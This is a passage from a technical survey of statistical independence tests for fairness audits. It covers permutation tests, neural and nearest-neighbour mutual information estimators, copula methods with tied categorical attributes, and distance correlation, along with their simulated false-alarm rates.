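With B shuffles, the p-value cannot be smaller than 1/(B + 1). With 19 shuffles the minimum is 5%, so the auditor can reject at the 5% level only if the observed estimate exceeds all the shuffled ones. More shuffles make the result depend less on chance and usually increase power.

Running many tests under one error budget requires far more shuffles. If an auditor divides a 5% level equally among 200 tests, each test has a level of 0.00025. The smallest possible p-value, 1/(B + 1), must be no larger than that, so B must be at least 3,999. With 999 shuffles, the p-value could not fall below 0.001, so no test could reject independence, however strong the dependence. Running 200 tests with 3,999 shuffles each requires about 800,000 estimates.

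Without the added 1 in the formula, the false alarm rate is no longer guaranteed to stay within the chosen level. With 20 shuffles, the share of shuffled values that reach the observed one is at most 5% when no more than one of them does. Under the null hypothesis, this happens in 2 out of 21 cases, so the false alarm rate is 9.5%. With 999 shuffles and a level of 0.00025, an auditor would obtain p = 0 in 1 out of 1,000 samples under the null hypothesis, which is four times the allowed rate.

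### Choices that void the guarantee

The proof requires the auditor to treat the observed data exactly as they treat the shuffled copies. Suppose the auditor runs the test for every k from 1 to 20 and reports the smallest p-value. Each test is valid at the 5% level, but 20 independent tests would raise at least one false alarm 64% of the time. Estimates for neighbouring values of k are strongly correlated, so the actual rate is lower, but it is still above 5%.

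Bins cause the same problem if the auditor chooses them by looking at the groups. If an auditor splits a continuous score where two groups differ most, between the 10th and 90th percentiles, and then tests the resulting two-by-two table at a nominal level of 5%, the test gives a false alarm about half the time in large samples. Shuffling the labels with the split held fixed does not help, because only the real labels influenced the choice of the split. To fix this, the auditor can place the split at a percentile of all scores, which shuffling leaves unchanged, or search for the best split again in every shuffled copy.

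Berrett and Samworth offer two valid ways to handle k. MINTauto generates 100 pairs of shuffled datasets and picks the k for which the two entropy estimates in a pair differ least. Because this step uses only shuffled data, the real pairing has no special influence on the choice. MINTav instead averages the joint entropy estimates over k = 1 to 20, in the original data and in each shuffled copy, and compares the averages. With the 100 shuffles they use, the false alarm rate is at most 5/101, or 4.95%.

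Permutation tests can also fail, less obviously, on regression residuals. An auditor might fit a linear model and then test whether its errors are independent of the explanatory variables. The true errors are unknown, so the auditor has to use the residuals, and each residual depends on the whole dataset through the fitted coefficients. Berrett and Samworth point out that the estimates from shuffled residuals are not exchangeable with the original estimate. Instead of shuffling, they draw new errors from an assumed distribution, such as the normal, and compute residuals from those in the same way. This restores the guarantee only if the assumed distribution is right.

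### The power of nearest-neighbour tests

Because the proof already covers false alarms, Berrett and Samworth's simulations mainly measure power. They used 200 records, a level of 5% and 5,000 repetitions for each setting, and compared MINT with four other tests, including one based on distance covariance and one based on the empirical copula. The three kinds of dependence were

- a density with a wave pattern, which becomes finer as its frequency increases while the true MI stays the same
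- points scattered around concentric circles
- a variable whose spread, but not its average, depends on the other variable.

No test was best on every pattern. MINT and MINTav did very well on the first two, where the dependence is local and a small k can detect it. The third is more global, and there Berrett and Samworth describe MINT as competitive but say that other methods may suit such cases better. MINTav was much more powerful than MINTauto. On the third pattern it also outperformed MINT with the best single k, which an auditor could not know in advance.

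In fairness audits, the most common difference is probably a shift in one group's scores, which is a global pattern. A simple comparison of averages or ranks is likely to detect such a shift with fewer records than a nearest-neighbour test. Nearest-neighbour tests are more useful when the auditor doesn't know what form the dependence takes. The simulations stop at 200 records, so they are weak evidence about audits with a million.

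Berrett and Samworth prove that, under smoothness conditions, the power of the shuffled test tends to 100% as n grows for any MI above a fixed positive value. They prove a stronger result for an auditor who knows the distribution of the attribute and can draw new labels from it instead of shuffling. The detectable MI can then shrink slightly faster than 1/√n. This could apply to an audit in which the auditor invents applicants and assigns each a sex at random. In a table of fixed size, G can detect even smaller MI, of order 1/n. Nearest-neighbour tests may therefore miss very small dependence that a test on a well-filled table would find.

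### Text outputs and neural estimates

To test text outputs, an auditor can convert each text into an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A language model computes these vectors so that similar texts get similar ones. As with merged categories, rejecting independence for the embeddings also rejects it for the original texts. A failure to reject is weaker evidence, because the embedding may have dropped the feature that differs between groups, such as a slightly colder tone.

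Distance-based estimates work poorly in many dimensions. The bound on KSG's bias shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of records and d is the total number of dimensions, so halving the bound takes 4 times as many records in two dimensions and 1,024 times as many in ten. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, put the practical limit of traditional estimators at around ten dimensions. Beyond that, shuffling would still control false alarms, but the test would have little power.

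Neural estimators replace distances with a network called a critic. The critic takes an output and an attribute value and returns a number f(r,a), and training pushes this number up for pairs that occur together and down for random pairs. MINE, from 2018, trains the critic to maximise

average of f over actual pairs − ln( average of e^f over random pairs )

With the exact averages, no critic can make this larger than the true MI. InfoNCE, from the same year, makes the comparison within batches of K records:

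(1/K) Σ f(r_i, a_i) − (1/K) Σ ln[ (1/K) Σ_j e^f(r_i, a_j) ]

Xu, Liu and Sutherland (2024) turned such estimates into independence tests in *Learning Representations for Independence Testing*, and believe they were the first to do so. They train the critic on one part of the data and run the permutation test on another.

This split is essential because a large network can memorise which text belongs to which group. It will then give high values to the actual pairs in its training data even if the system treats the groups alike. If the auditor shuffles the labels of those same records and keeps the critic fixed, the shuffled pairs get lower values, and the test rejects nearly every time. The permutation argument fails because the critic was trained on only one arrangement of the labels. On records not used for training, tuning or early stopping, the critic is a fixed function, so the argument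 holds. Retraining the critic for every shuffled copy would also be valid, but 500 shuffles would need 501 rounds of training.

Shuffling also removes most of the differences between neural estimators. In the InfoNCE formula, the second term combines every output with every attribute value in the batch, so reordering the labels changes only the first term. The test therefore depends only on whether the critic gives higher values, on average, to the actual pairs than to shuffled ones. Xu and colleagues show that the same holds for MINE and several other bounds, including NWJ. These methods train different critics, but they all use the same test statistic once the critic is fixed.

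For a categorical attribute, an ordinary classifier can serve as the critic, as in Steinberg and colleagues' estimate. Shuffling doesn't change the group shares in that estimate, so the test statistic is the average log-probability the classifier assigns to the actual group on held-out records.

### Measured false alarm rates and power

Xu and colleagues measured false alarm rates on nine independent datasets, with 512 test records, 500 shuffles and a nominal level of 5%. Over 400 tests per dataset, the rates ranged from 4.4% to 5.4% for InfoNCE and from 4.2% to 6.4% for NWJ. If the true rate were exactly 5%, 400 tests would usually give a measured rate between about 3% and 7%, so these results are consistent with the guarantee.

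Their experiments on power covered four problems:

- normal mixtures with up to 50 dimensions, of which only two are dependent
- the wave pattern from the MINT simulations
- a simulated rat's brain activity and the direction of its head
- the sugar content and quality rating of wines.

The most reliable test used a neural network to learn features of each variable and HSIC to measure the covariance between them. It reached full power with fewer test records than the MI-based tests and kept to its nominal false alarm rate about as well as they did, with rates between 4.3% and 6.2%. HSIC does not estimate MI, though a rescaled version of it is a lower bound on MI. An auditor who only needs a test therefore has little reason to insist on MI for complex outputs. But none of the four problems involved text or protected attributes, so the ranking might be different in an audit.

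Splitting the data leaves fewer records for the test. Xu and colleagues compared methods at different dataset sizes on the normal mixtures and the wave pattern, keeping only 10% of the records for the test. On small datasets, simpler HSIC tests, which need no training and use every record, outperformed some of the neural tests. On large datasets, those neural tests did better. Auditors with hundreds of thousands of records have plenty to split, but those with a few hundred are probably better off without a trained critic.

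### How accurate are the neural estimates?

A permutation test is valid even if the MI estimate is wrong, but an auditor who compares the MI with a tolerance needs an accurate estimate. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, prove that InfoNCE measures a different quantity, which is below the MI whenever the MI is positive. If the true MI is 2 bits, InfoNCE cannot exceed 1.19 bits with K = 4 or 1.93 bits with K = 64. They conclude that InfoNCE is not a valid MI estimator and propose a modified version that removes much of the bias.

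This flaw matters less in fairness audits than in other applications. With K = 64 and a true MI of 0.01 nats, the formula from Ryu and colleagues limits InfoNCE to about 0.0098 nats, a negligible loss. InfoNCE also cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size, but that limit is 7 bits for batches of 128, and the MI with two groups is never more than 1 bit.

Training on limited data is a bigger concern. Abdelaleem and colleagues argue that no estimator is accurate for all data, and that neural estimates can fail while users have no accepted way to detect it. MINE's estimates also vary a lot from sample to sample. In Abdelaleem and colleagues' experiments with practically unlimited data, InfoNCE and a related estimator slightly underestimated low MI values after a simple nonlinear transformation of one variable.

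They found that neural estimates can be reliable if a few underlying factors explain the dependence, even when the data have many more dimensions. In simulations with 500 dimensions, as few as 256 records were enough. Their procedure stops training early, repeats the estimate on subsamples of different sizes to check for bias, and reports a confidence interval. On a standard collection of 40 test problems, it matched or outperformed other estimators and was the only method that flagged unreliable results.

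## Copula-based measures and the problem of tied values

Copula methods replace every value with its rank, so rescaling a score does not change the result. For continuous data, the critical values depend only on the number of records, so the auditor can skip most of the shuffling. However, a protected attribute is usually a category that many records share, and these ties can make the standard critical values badly wrong.

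### From joint distributions to ranks

Let F_R(r) be the probability of an output at or below r, and F_A(a) the same for the attribute. If both variables are continuous, U = F_R(R) and V = F_A(A) are each uniform between 0 and 1. The copula C is the joint distribution of U and V. Sklar's theorem, which Ma (2025), in *Copula Entropy*, calls the core of copula theory, states that every joint distribution F can be written as

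F(r,a) = C( F_R(r), F_A(a) )

and that C is unique if both variables are continuous. Differentiating gives p(r,a) = c(u,v) p(r) p(a), where c is the density of the copula. This density is therefore the ratio inside the logarithm of the MI formula, and

I(R;A) = ∫∫ c(u,v) ln c(u,v) du dv

The entropy of the copula is the same integral with a minus sign, so MI is the negative of this entropy. Ma and Sun proved this in 2008 and named the quantity copula entropy. When the variables are independent, c is 1 everywhere and the entropy is 0, its highest possible value.

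The mutual information (I) of two continuous variables can be infinite, so Geenens, Lafaye de Micheaux and Zou (2026), in *Deep-testing*, normalise it as √(1 − e^(−2I)), which runs from 0 to 1. For two normally distributed variables, this equals the absolute value of their correlation. The lender's ten-point approval gap, with mutual information of 0.0067 nats, is 0.115 on this scale.

### One null distribution for each n

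Suppose an auditor sorts n records by score and writes down the ranks of a continuous attribute, such as income, in that order. If score and income are independent, all n! orders are equally likely, whatever their distributions, so any statistic that uses only ranks has the same null distribution for all continuous data with n records.

The auditor can therefore draw n pairs of independent uniform numbers, compute the statistic, repeat this many times and take the 95th percentile as the critical value. Geenens and colleagues calibrate their tests this way. If all the variables were continuous and n were the same throughout, the 200 tests in the earlier example would need 3,999 simulations and 200 estimates instead of about 800,000 estimates.

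### The main statistics for continuous data

The empirical copula C_n(u,v) is the share of records whose ranks, divided by n, are at most u for the output and at most v for the attribute. Under independence it should be close to uv. Deheuvels, and later Genest and Rémillard, measured the distance with

S_n = n ∫∫ ( C_n(u,v) − uv )² du dv

For continuous data in large samples, the null distribution is a weighted sum of squared standard normal variables, with weights 1/(π⁴j²k²) for j, k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Its mean is 1/36, or about 0.028, and its 5% critical value is about 0.058.

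Hoeffding's D averages the same squared difference over the data instead of over the whole square:

D = ∫∫ ( C(u,v) − uv )² dC(u,v)

To estimate it, the auditor counts for each record the number Q of other records that are lower on both variables. With s and t for the record's two ranks, and sums over all records, the estimate is

30 [ (n−2)(n−3) Σ Q(Q−1) + Σ (s−1)(s−2)(t−1)(t−2) − 2(n−2) Σ (s−2)(t−2)Q ] / [ n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4) ]

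The factor of 30 makes the maximum 1. In large samples, multiplying this estimate by n/30 and then adding 1/36 gives a statistic with the same null distribution as S_n, so the estimate's 5% critical value is about 0.92/n.

Copula entropy does not have such a simple null distribution. The usual estimate applies a nearest-neighbour entropy formula to the ranks, and its critical value comes from simulation or shuffling. In *A novel characterization and new simple tests of multivariate independence using copulas*, González-Barrios and Gutiérrez-Peña (2019) instead approximate the copula by a grid of cells of constant density. They measure its distance from independence in several ways, including the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and simulate the critical values.

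Chatterjee's coefficient is the simplest to compute. Chatterjee (2019), in *A New Coefficient of Correlation*, sorts the records by one variable, X, and adds up the jumps between consecutive ranks of the other variable, Y:

ξ(X,Y) = 1 − 3 Σ |r(i+1) − r(i)| / (n² − 1)

If Y depends on X, neighbouring records have similar ranks, so the jumps are small. The limit of ξ is 0 exactly when X and Y are independent and 1 exactly when Y is a function of X. Under independence with a continuous Y, √n ξ is approximately normal with mean 0 and variance 2/5. Chatterjee found this approximation roughly valid from about 20 records. The auditor rejects independence at the 5% level if ξ exceeds 1.04/√n, which is 0.033 for 1,000 records.

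Chatterjee's test has low power against weak dependence. *Kernel Estimation of Chatterjee's Dependence Coefficient* (Azadkia and Dette, 2026) compares tests by the smallest correlation they can detect between normally distributed variables. For Chatterjee's test, this correlation shrinks as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of records, so halving it takes 16 times as many records. An ordinary rank correlation test needs only four times as many. The paper uses a smoothing method to estimate the same quantity as Chatterjee's coefficient, which in copula terms is 6 ∫∫ (∂C/∂u)² du dv − 2. With this method, the smallest detectable correlation shrinks at a rate close to n^(−3/8), so halving it takes a little over six times as many records.

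### fastMI and its false alarm rates

*fastMI* (Purkayastha and Song, 2022) estimates the copula density directly. It converts the ranks to a scale between 0 and 1 and then to normal scores, because density estimates on a square are unreliable near its edges. It estimates the density of the normal scores with a method based on the fast Fourier transform, which chooses the amount of smoothing from the data. It then converts the result back to a copula density and averages the logarithm of that density over the records.

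The test shuffles one variable 1,000 times. Purkayastha and Song compared its false alarm rate at a nominal 5% with those of two other copula-based estimators, JMI and ECMI, for pairs of single variables and for pairs of two-dimensional vectors:

| Estimator | Single variables, n = 128 | Single variables, n = 256 | Vectors, n = 128 | Vectors, n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastMI | 3–4% | 4% | 4–8% | 3–7% |
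| JMI | 4–6% | 6–7% | 4–8% | 2–8% |
| ECMI | 4–5% | 4–7% | 3–8% | 2–10% |

They describe all these rates as very close to 5%. If the true rate is 5%, a range from 2% to 10% is plausible with about 100 simulated datasets per rate, but not with 1,000. The single-variable simulations use three families of copulas (Clayton, Gaussian and Gumbel), but all three reduce to the same independence copula when the dependence is zero. They therefore don't test three different situations, and any differences between their results are simulation noise. The permutation argument is better evidence than these simulations that fastMI holds its level.

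One estimate on 5,000 records took about 6 seconds (JMI took 62), so 1,000 shuffles would take more than an hour and a half. For two continuous variables, simulating the null distribution once for each n would avoid repeating the shuffles for every test. Purkayastha and Song restrict the method to continuous data and use only such data in their simulations.

### Why a category has no unique copula

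In the lender's 1,000 applications with equal approval rates, refusals take up the first 75% of the output scale, and group 1 takes up the first 50% of the attribute scale. Sklar's theorem fixes the copula at only one point inside the square, C(0.75, 0.5) = 0.375. Within each of the table's four cells, the records could be spread evenly or lie along a diagonal, and the table would be the same. *The checkerboard copula and dependence concepts* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme case, in which one variable is constant and every copula fits.

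Different compatible copulas have different entropies, so "minus the entropy of the copula" no longer has a single value. Standard formulas can then give nonsense. Suppose a system approves everyone in one group and refuses everyone in another of equal size. If the auditor codes refusal and the approved group as 0, and approval and the refused group as 1, Hoeffding's D, which is computed from the joint distribution function, is zero. Swapping the group codes changes it to 1/32.

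Nearest-neighbour estimates of copula entropy fail in a different way. All members of a group share one attribute rank, so the points lie on a few lines and the estimated entropy falls without limit as n grows. For example, when 10,000 records are split equally between two groups, the score does not depend on the group and k = 3, the MI estimate is more than 6 nats. The true MI is zero, and with two equal groups it could not exceed 0.69 nats.

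According to *Some copula inference procedures adapted to the presence of ties* (2016), many copula tests derived for continuous data reject too often when rounding creates ties. With a categorical attribute, such tests can reject too often or too rarely.

### Row order, random order and mid-ranks

Software has to give tied records some rank, and some ranking functions use their order in the file. In the following file, sorted by group, one person in three is approved in each group:

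| Row | Group | Decision | Rank by row order | Mid-rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Refused | 1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1 | Approved | 5 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 1 | Refused | 2 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2 | Refused | 3 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2 | Approved | 6 | 5.5 |
| 6 | 2 | Refused | 4 | 2.5 |

Ranking by row order gives group 1 an average rank of 2.67 and group 2 an average of 4.33, although their approval rates are identical. If the auditor also ranks the groups by row order, from 1 to 6, Spearman's correlation (the ordinary correlation between ranks) is 0.54. In a longer file with the same pattern, the correlation stays near 0.56, but the two-sided 5% critical value drops to about 0.06 at 1,000 records, so the test gives a false alarm every time.

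Shuffling the labels afterwards does not help, because only the original labels match the row order. Even with a continuous score, breaking ties among the group labels by row order produces a false correlation of about 0.5 if the file is sorted by group and then by score within each group.

Mid-ranks give each tied record the average of the ranks the tied records occupy. In the example, both groups then have an average rank of 3.5, and the correlation is zero. But mid-ranks vary less than untied ranks, so a test that uses the critical value for continuous data rejects independence too rarely unless the auditor rescales the statistic.

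Random tie-breaking spreads each category evenly over its part of the scale. For a record in category a, the auditor draws a uniform number W between 0 and 1 and uses

V = P(A < a) + W · P(A = a)

In a sample, this amounts to ordering tied records at random. If R and A are independent and the auditor breaks ties in each separately, the two rank orders are also independent, so all n! pairings are equally likely. The critical values for continuous data are therefore exact for any n and any group sizes.

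Breaking ties at random adds noise, which lowers power. In a rank correlation test with two equal groups, random tie-breaking requires about a third more records than mid-ranks to detect the same weak dependence. If one group makes up only 10% of the records, it requires about 3.7 times as many as mid-ranks. The result also changes from run to run, so an auditor who repeats the tie-breaking until the test rejects loses control of the false alarm rate.

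### The checkerboard copula

Instead of drawing random positions, the auditor can work with the copula that they would produce on average. This is the checkerboard copula, also called the multilinear copula. It has a constant density within each cell of the table:

c = p(r,a) / ( p(r) p(a) )

For the lender with approval rates of 30% and 20%, these densities are the four ratios in the original MI calculation, so the negative of this copula's entropy is again 0.0067 nats. Lin and colleagues prove that the checkerboard copula has the largest entropy of all compatible copulas, so any other choice would give an MI at least as large. They also note that the checkerboard copula equals the independence copula exactly when the variables are independent.

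*On the empirical multilinear copula process for count data* (Genest, Nešlehová and Rémillard, 2014) shows that the G and Pearson statistics for a contingency table are integrals over the checkerboard copula of the observed data. If c is the density of that copula, G is −2n times the copula's entropy and Pearson's statistic is n ∫∫ (c − 1)² du dv. For a categorical output and attribute, copula entropy therefore gives no information beyond the plug-in estimate of mutual information.

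Genest and colleagues also compute S_n from the checkerboard copula and derive its limiting distribution for count data. The test detects any dependence if n is large enough, but its null distribution depends on how common the categories are. For a continuous score and two groups with shares q and 1 − q, S_n becomes q(1 − q)/3 times the two-sample Cramér-von Mises statistic, which compares the two groups' score distributions. The 5% critical value is 0.038 for equal groups and 0.014 for a 90/10 split, compared with 0.058 when both variables are continuous.

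For the general case they use a multiplier bootstrap, which gives each record's contribution to the copula process a random weight with mean 0 and variance 1 and recomputes S_n many times. They tested it on 1,000 independent datasets of 100 records for each of ten pairs of count distributions, at a nominal level of 5%. Four of the pairs show the pattern:

| Distributions of the two variables | S_n | Pearson, chi-squared | Pearson, Monte Carlo |
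|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial (3 trials), both | 4.6% | 4.5% | 4.6% |
| Poisson with mean 1, both | 4.9% | 9.6% | 7.1% |
| Poisson with mean 20, both | 4.8% | 14.6% | 4.4% |
| Poisson with mean 20 and geometric | 4.9% | 17.0% | 6.1% |

The false alarm rate of S_n stayed between 4.5% and 5.2% across all ten pairs. The chi-squared approximation failed in the sparse tables, as it did in Zhang and Zhang's simulations. The Monte Carlo version had a false alarm rate of 7.1% for two pairs. A correctly computed p-value would not usually produce a rate that high in 1,000 datasets, so an implementation fault may be responsible.

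S_n also had much more power in most settings. For two binomial variables with moderate dependence (a Gaussian copula with Kendall's tau of 0.2), it rejected independence in 73.5% of samples, compared with 41.9% for Pearson's test. However, in all of these simulations high values of one variable tended to go with high values of the other, which favors S_n because it uses the order of the categories. Race, unlike age bands, has no such order. With three or more unordered groups, S_n depends on the arbitrary order in which the auditor codes them, whereas MI does not.

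*Tests of Independence and Randomness for Arbitrary Data Using Copula-Based Covariances* (Nasri and Rémillard, 2023) offers a simpler option. Its Spearman-type statistic is the correlation r between the two variables' mid-ranks, rescaled by the actual spread of those mid-ranks. Nasri and Rémillard prove that √n r is approximately standard normal under independence, whatever the distributions of the two variables. With two binary variables, n r² equals Pearson's chi-squared statistic. The test can miss dependence that is not monotone, such as a middle age band with lower scores than both the youngest and the oldest. In simulations, they found false alarm rates close to 5%, but only for time series.

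### Chatterjee's coefficient with ties

If Y has ties, Chatterjee replaces the denominator and writes

ξ(X,Y) = 1 − n Σ |r(i+1) − r(i)| / ( 2 Σ l(i)(n − l(i)) )

where r(i) counts the records with a value of Y at or below that of record i, and l(i) those at or above it. The variance of √n ξ under independence now depends on the categories of Y, and Chatterjee gives an estimator for it. The formula leads to the following values for equally common categories:

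| Y | Variance of √n ξ | False alarm rate if the auditor assumes 2/5 |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 0.40 | 5% |
| 4 groups | 0.52 | 7.5% |
| 3 groups | 0.625 | 9.4% |
| 2 groups | 1 | 14.9% |

For two groups, the variance is 1 whatever their sizes. The coefficient reduces to 1 − nS/(2 n₁ n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes and S is the number of times the group changes between consecutive records sorted by X, so the test is the Wald-Wolfowitz runs test from 1940. With two groups of 500, independence implies about 500 changes, and the auditor rejects it at the 5% level if there are fewer than about 474.

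The coefficient is not symmetric, so the auditor has to choose a direction. ξ(A,R) sorts the records by group and compares the scores of neighbouring records. Its variance is 2/5 if the score is continuous, but most neighbours are tied on group, so the auditor has to order them at random. ξ(R,A) sorts the records by score and compares the groups of neighbouring records. It needs no random tie-breaking if the score is continuous, and it measures how well the output predicts the group. This direction suits a categorical attribute better, provided the auditor uses the variance for tied data.

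Galton's data on 700 sweet peas show how much Chatterjee's coefficient can depend on which variable is used for sorting. The mother plants' pea diameters take only seven values, while the daughters' take many more. Chatterjee obtained 0.11 when sorting by mother and 0.92 when sorting by daughter. Each recorded daughter diameter occurs with only one mother diameter, probably because of how the data were recorded. In an audit, a score whose last decimals happened to reveal the group would produce the same pattern. Taking the larger of the two coefficients would detect dependence in either direction, but Chatterjee has no null distribution for that maximum and suggests a permutation test.

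### Which methods have a proven level

| Method | False alarm rate with a categorical attribute |
|---|---|
| Any rank statistic after independent random tie-breaking | Exact for every n, using critical values for continuous data |
| Nasri and Rémillard's rank correlation | Proven in large samples |
| Chatterjee's coefficient with the variance for ties | Proven in large samples |
| S_n from the checkerboard copula | Proven limit, but the critical value depends on the category shares |
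| Hoeffding's D, nearest-neighbour copula entropy, fastMI, González-Barrios and Gutiérrez-Peña's grid tests, Azadkia and Dette's kernel test | No proven level with the standard critical values, which assume continuous data |

If the records are exchangeable and the handling of ties ignores row order, shuffling the labels keeps the false alarm rate of every method in the table at or below the chosen level. Shuffling does not correct a wrong estimate, such as the 6 nats from nearest-neighbour copula entropy.

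## Simulated false alarm rates and computing cost on large samples

Several tests keep their false alarm rate at the chosen level only in large samples, and the proofs don't show how large the samples must be. To check this, researchers simulate many datasets in which the two variables are independent, test each one at the 5% level and report the share of rejections. Zhang's simulations of G used up to 15,000 records, and most others used 10,000 or fewer. On a million records, some tests also require too much computation to run in their original form.

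### How precise is a simulated rate?

If the true false alarm rate is p and the simulation uses M datasets, the standard error of the measured rate is √(p(1 − p)/M). With p = 5% and M = 1,000, this is 0.69 percentage points, so about 95% of simulations of a correct test give a rate between 3.6% and 6.4%. With 5,000 datasets the range is 4.4% to 5.6%, and with the 50,000 that Zhang used, it is 4.8% to 5.2%. The number of records in each dataset does not affect this precision.

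If a paper reports a hundred rates for a correct test, a few will usually fall outside the expected range, so a consistent deviation is stronger evidence of a fault than one high value. Simulations at the 5% level are also little help in judging false alarm rates at the much smaller levels that auditors need when they run many tests. At a level of 0.00025, a correct test gives one false alarm in 4,000 datasets on average, and measuring that rate to within about 20% takes roughly 400,000 datasets.

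### Distance covariance and HSIC

Distance covariance and the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) are the main alternatives to MI as general measures of dependence. Xu and colleagues' most reliable test used HSIC. Both measures compare pairs of records. If the output and the attribute are independent, two people with very different outputs are no more likely than any other pair to differ in the attribute.

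To compute distance covariance, the auditor takes the distances between all pairs of outputs. From each distance, the auditor subtracts the average distance for each of the two records and adds back the overall average. The attribute values get the same treatment. With D_R(i,j) and D_A(i,j) for the centred distances,

dCov² = (1/n²) Σ D_R(i,j) D_A(i,j)

The squared distance correlation is the squared distance covariance between the output and the attribute, divided by the geometric mean of the squared distance covariances of the output with itself and the attribute with itself. It ranges from 0 to 1. If the distances have finite averages, its true value is 0 exactly when the output and the attribute are independent.

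HSIC replaces the distances with similarities, often computed with the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), whose width σ the auditor has to choose. Zhang, Filippi and colleagues (2016) explain in *Large-Scale Kernel Methods for Independence Testing* that distance covariance is HSIC with a particular kernel. Like MI, HSIC measures how far the joint distribution is from the product of the two variables' separate distributions, but it needs no density estimate.

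With two groups coded 0 and 1, and group shares s and 1 − s, distance covariance reduces to

dCov² = 2 s²(1 − s)² ( 2 D₁₂ − D₁ − D₂ )

where D₁₂ is the average distance between outputs from different groups, and D₁ and D₂ are the averages within each group. For the lender with approval rates of 30% and 20%, these are 0.38, 0.42 and 0.32, and the squared distance correlation is 0.0133. Multiplying it by the 1,000 records gives 13.3, which is Pearson's chi-squared statistic. The two agree for every two-by-two table, so distance correlation adds nothing for yes-or-no decisions and two groups. It is more useful for scores and text.

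### A closed-form critical value for distance correlation

The null distribution of distance correlation depends on the data, so auditors usually obtain the critical value by shuffling. Shen, Panda and Vogelstein (2019), in *The Chi-Square Test of Distance Correlation*, found a way to avoid this. They use a version of the squared coefficient with its upward bias removed. Under independence, n times this coefficient approaches

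Σ w (N² − 1)

where each N is an independent standard normal variable and the squares of the weights w add up to 1. The mean is therefore always 0 and the variance always 2, whatever the data. Only the shape varies. With a single weight the sum is a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom, minus 1, and with many small weights it is close to normal.

Shen and colleagues use the chi-squared shape, which has the heavier upper tail, and reject independence at the 5% level when n times the coefficient exceeds 2.84. If the true shape is normal, the false alarm rate is only 2.2%. An older t-test assumes the normal shape, which lowers the critical value to about 2.33 and means the false alarm rate can reach 6.8%. In their simulations, they measured a rate of about 7% for the t-test and between 2% and 5% for their own test. They prove that their test is valid for large n if the level is small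 enough, and report that in practice it is valid with at least 20 records at any level up to 5%.

The most common audit of a scoring system compares a continuous score between two groups. If the auditor replaces the scores with their ranks, the weights are proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, whatever the group sizes. The false alarm rate is then about 4.9%, so the test is barely conservative.

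### False alarm rates with up to 10,000 records

Kontemeniotis, Vargiakakis and Tsagris (2025), in *On independence testing using the (partial) distance correlation*, compared this chi-squared test with a 500-shuffle permutation test and with the Pearson correlation. They simulated 15 pairs of distributions at sample sizes from 50 to 10,000 records, with 1,000 datasets per setting. All the distributions are continuous, so the results do not cover yes-or-no attributes. The table gives the average false alarm rate over the 15 pairs and the rate for the pair with the largest deviation. That pair is a Cauchy variable and a mixture of two skewed t distributions, both with very heavy tails.

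| Records | Average: permutation | Average: chi-squared | Average: Pearson correlation | Heavy tails: permutation | Heavy tails: chi-squared | Heavy tails: Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.0% | 4.9% | 4.8% | 6.0% | 4.6% | 6.4% |
| 1,000 | 4.9% | 4.2% | 4.9% | 4.5% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| 10,000 | 4.9% | 4.2% | 4.7% | 5.2% | 2.4% | 1.3% |

Each average is based on 15,000 datasets, so 4.2% is a real shortfall from the nominal rate. The shortfall comes from the shape of the limiting distribution, not from a lack of data, so it does not shrink between 1,000 and 10,000 records. With heavy-tailed data, the Pearson correlation test becomes more conservative as n grows, while the permutation test shows no such trend.

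The same study reports false alarm rates of up to 81% for partial distance correlation. Those results are for a different null hypothesis, conditional independence, so they are not evidence against the tests in the table.

Jones (2026), in *A New Measure of Dependence Between Continuous and Multinomial Random Variables*, studies a combination closer to an audit, a continuous score and a group label. For two groups with score densities f₁ and f₂, the measure is the Hellinger distance

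√( 1 − ∫ √( f₁(r) f₂(r) ) dr )

It is 0 if the densities are the same and 1 if they don't overlap. Unlike some rivals, it does not depend on how the auditor codes the groups. In one of Jones's examples with three groups, changing the codes from 0, 1, 2 to 0, 2, 1 lowered the distance correlation from 0.988 to 0.812. (Shen and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each group its own column of zeros and ones.)

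Jones estimates the densities on half of the records and averages their ratios over the other half. When the variables are independent, the rescaled estimate is approximately normal, which gives a closed-form p-value. Jones measured the false alarm rate on 1,000 simulated datasets at each sample size, using a uniform score and a yes-or-no label that was "yes" for 40% of records. The rate was 7.4% at 500 records, 7.1% at 1,000 and 4.8% at 10,000.

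At the two smaller sample sizes, the false alarm rates are well outside the range for a correct test, so Jones's conclusion that the test controls type I error is too strong for those sizes. The result at 10,000 records may not hold for small minorities. If a group makes up 1% of those records, the method has about 50 members from which to estimate the group's density. The formula covers more than two groups, but Jones gives false alarm rates only for two.

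Rank tests did well at similar sample sizes. Lin and Han (2021), in *On boosting the power of Chatterjee's rank correlation*, simulated independent normal variables with 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 records. Hoeffding's D, the Pearson correlation and four versions of Chatterjee's coefficient all had false alarm rates between 4.0% and 5.9%, which is consistent with correct tests. Their power differed far more. With a correlation of 0.07 in 5,000 records, Hoeffding's D rejected independence in 99.6% of datasets. The version of Chatterjee's coefficient that compares each record with one neighbour rejected it in 8.9%. Comparing each record with 200 neighbours raised this to 89.7%, but took almost 100 times as long.

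The null hypothesis also determines which rejections are false alarms. *A Powerful Bootstrap Test of Independence in High Dimensions* (Olivares, Olma and Wilhelm, 2026) presents a test of whether one variable is independent of each of many others, and gives the example of a prediction and a set of protected characteristics. In simulations with 500 records and 50 characteristics, the test held its 5% level. Two tests based on distance covariance rejected more than 5% of the time when the prediction was independent of each characteristic separately but not of their combination. An auditor concerned with intersecting groups would consider those rejections correct.

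### From 10,000 records to a million

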